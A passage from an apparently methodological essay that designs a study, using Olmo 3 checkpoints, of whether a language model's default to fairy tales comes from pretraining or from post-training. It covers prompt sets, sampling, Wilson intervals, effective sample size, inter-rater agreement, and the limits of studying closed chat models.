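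When the team replaced this short instruction with ChatGPT's leaked long system prompt, the style of GPT-3.5 Turbo became closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to that of its own earlier output. The long prompt did not ask for a continuation, so the researchers put that request after the passage instead, and its new position may explain some of the shift.

### A study of the fairy-tale default

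With suitable checkpoints and prompts, a researcher can test whether a model family's tendency to default to fairy tales comes from pretraining or post-training. Olmo 3 7B is the practical substitute for the ChatGPT that Benzon used, and it is small enough to run cheaply.

The study begins with a pilot in which the researcher asks the finished Instruct model for a story a few hundred times. The pilot is needed because Olmo may not default to fairy tales. Hamilton and Mimno found many lighthouse stories in the output of its Think version. If fairy tales are uncommon, the same design can test whichever kind of story is common.

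The main study uses six checkpoints along the path that led to Instruct:

1. the end of general pretraining, before mid-training
2. the finished base model
3. Think after SFT, from which Instruct's own SFT started
4. Instruct after SFT
5. Instruct after DPO
6. the final Instruct model

Leaving out the third would credit Instruct's SFT with changes that an earlier stage had made.

**Prompts.** All six checkpoints receive two sets of plain-text prompts. One set is 100 document openings that lead into a story without suggesting a genre, such as the fiction page of a general magazine, a message sharing a story with a writing group, or the introduction to a reading on a radio programme. Someone outside the study should check the openings for clues to genre, such as children, castles or crime.

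The other set is 100 short dialogues. In each, one speaker makes three ordinary requests, such as for a spelling or a train time, and gets an answer to each. The speaker then asks for a story, and the text stops where the reply would begin. The earlier exchanges show the model the format without giving it an example of a story. In half of the dialogues both speakers are people, and in the other half an AI assistant answers. This split tests whether the base model has learned to tell stories the way chatbots do.

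The four post-trained checkpoints also receive the same dialogues and the bare request "Tell me a story", both in the chat template. The system prompt stays the same throughout. Every story is sampled in a fresh context at temperature 1 without top-p.

The researcher collects 400 stories from each checkpoint for each kind of prompt. Base models sometimes write something other than a story, so the software keeps sampling until every prompt has its quota, and the researcher reports how many attempts this took. If a prompt rarely leads to a story at one checkpoint, the researcher should drop it for all of them.

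Suppose 48 of the base model's 400 stories are fairy tales, or 12%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use the Wilson interval for percentages of this kind, which works well even near 0% or 100%. For an observed share p in n independent stories, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.12 and n = 400, the interval runs from 9.2% to 15.6%.

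The formula assumes that the stories are independent, but stories from the same opening will tend to resemble one another. If each opening supplies m stories, and ρ measures how strongly they agree, the effective sample size is

n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

Writing more openings is much better than sampling the same ones repeatedly. If ρ is 0.2, forty openings with ten stories each are worth only 143 independent stories. A hundred openings with four stories each are worth 250, although the total is still 400. Sampling a hundred stories from each of the forty openings would produce 4,000 stories worth only 192.

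At an effective sample size of 250, the interval around 12% widens to between 8.5% and 16.6%. That is precise enough to distinguish a rare kind of story from a default, but less adequate for comparing neighbouring training stages. If fairy tales rose from 70% after SFT to 80% after DPO, the margin of error on that 10-point increase would be about 7.5 points either way. Comparing the two checkpoints prompt by prompt would usually narrow that margin.

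The researcher writes the definitions for coding the stories before seeing any results. A story might count as a fairy tale if it has at least two of three features: magic that the characters accept as normal, an undated kingdom or village, and stock figures such as a witch or a talking animal. Readers code the ending separately as happy, unhappy, mixed or unfinished. They also note any lighthouses and recurring names.

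Readers should not know which checkpoint wrote a story, so the software removes any template markers. It also cuts off text after the story ends, since a base model may continue into another document. Two readers code the same sample independently. Raw agreement can mislead when one category is rare. If each reader marks 12% of stories as fairy tales, they will agree on about 79% of stories by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible. In this example, 95% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.76.

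The design produces 8,000 stories, so a language model would have to code most of them. Comparing its labels with those in the human-coded sample shows how often it makes mistakes. Suppose it recognises 95% of the fairy tales and wrongly flags 5% of the other stories. A true share of 12% would then appear as 15.8%. To recover the 12%, the researcher can subtract the 5% false-alarm rate and divide by 0.9, the difference between the two rates. These error rates should be estimated separately for base and chat models, because a base model's stories may be messier and harder to classify.

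**Conclusions.** The table lists the main patterns that could appear and what each would mean.

| Where fairy tales are common | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| In later checkpoints but not the base model, on the same plain text | Post-training created the default |
| In the base model, after both document openings and dialogues | The default was there before post-training |
| At every checkpoint after a request, but not after document openings | A request for a story calls for a fairy tale, even without post-training |
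| In the base model, only when an AI assistant answers | The base model has learned how chatbots tell stories |
| In later checkpoints, only inside the template | Post-training tied the habit to the chat format |

In the first case, the checkpoint where the share jumps shows which training stage caused the change. If the share rises from 12% in the base model to 85% in Think after SFT and changes little afterwards, the demonstrations explain the rise and preference training is not needed. This would not show whether any SFT would have the same effect or only SFT on these answers. To find out, the researcher can look up the training requests that ask for a story without naming a genre and code the answers in the same way. If most of those answers are fairy tales, imitation is enough to explain the rise. For DPO, the researcher would compare the accepted answers with the rejected ones.

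The second result would support Benzon's idea of a prototype, and the checkpoint from before mid-training would help explain it. If fairy tales are already common before mid-training, the general pretraining data produced the default. If they become common only in the finished base model, mid-training is the more likely source. The same comparison would also help explain the fourth result, because a model could have learned about chatbots from web pages or from mid-training instructions.

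The third result is easy to overlook. People may say "Tell me a story" mostly at bedtime, in which case a base model that predicts human conversation well would answer with a fairy tale. Researchers who tested only document openings would miss this and attribute the fairy tale to post-training. The fifth result needs care because a chat model may handle plain text badly in general. Testing the bare request in the template shows how strong the default is in ordinary use, and adding three earlier exchanges shows whether they weaken it.

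The result could also be mixed. Fairy tales might make up 40% of the base model's stories and 90% of the final model's, which would mean that pretraining supplied a strong tendency and post-training strengthened it. Results from one model family can't establish a general rule. Researchers could repeat part of the study with Olmo Hybrid. Comparing the base and chat versions of Trinity Large, a much bigger model, would show whether they differ in the same way, but not which stage of post-training is responsible.

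### When only the chat model is available

A researcher studying a closed model can still find out what the assistant does by default and what it can do when instructed, but not how often the base model would write a particular kind of story.

A plain-text interface doesn't solve this problem. Milička and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continues text without a chat format, and note that it had still gone through RLHF. In English it imitated the style of the human texts very well at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it scored second-worst of all the models. Some people have tried to undo post-training and recover something like the base model, but nobody can tell how close they came without the original checkpoint.

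A chat model's estimate of how often its closed base model writes fairy tales might help if researchers first check such estimates against real samples from several open model families. If the estimates were usually within ten percentage points, a similar margin might be reasonable for the closed model. If they failed for one family in three, the method would be too unreliable. Even good results would apply only to models with similar post-training, and a closed model's developer may not disclose how it was trained.

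Any study of a closed model should also record the exact model name, the date, the full prompt and the settings, and keep all the outputs. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o for their sampling experiments, and Dierking and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to study steerability. After the shutdown, other researchers will have only the published results and any saved outputs to work from.
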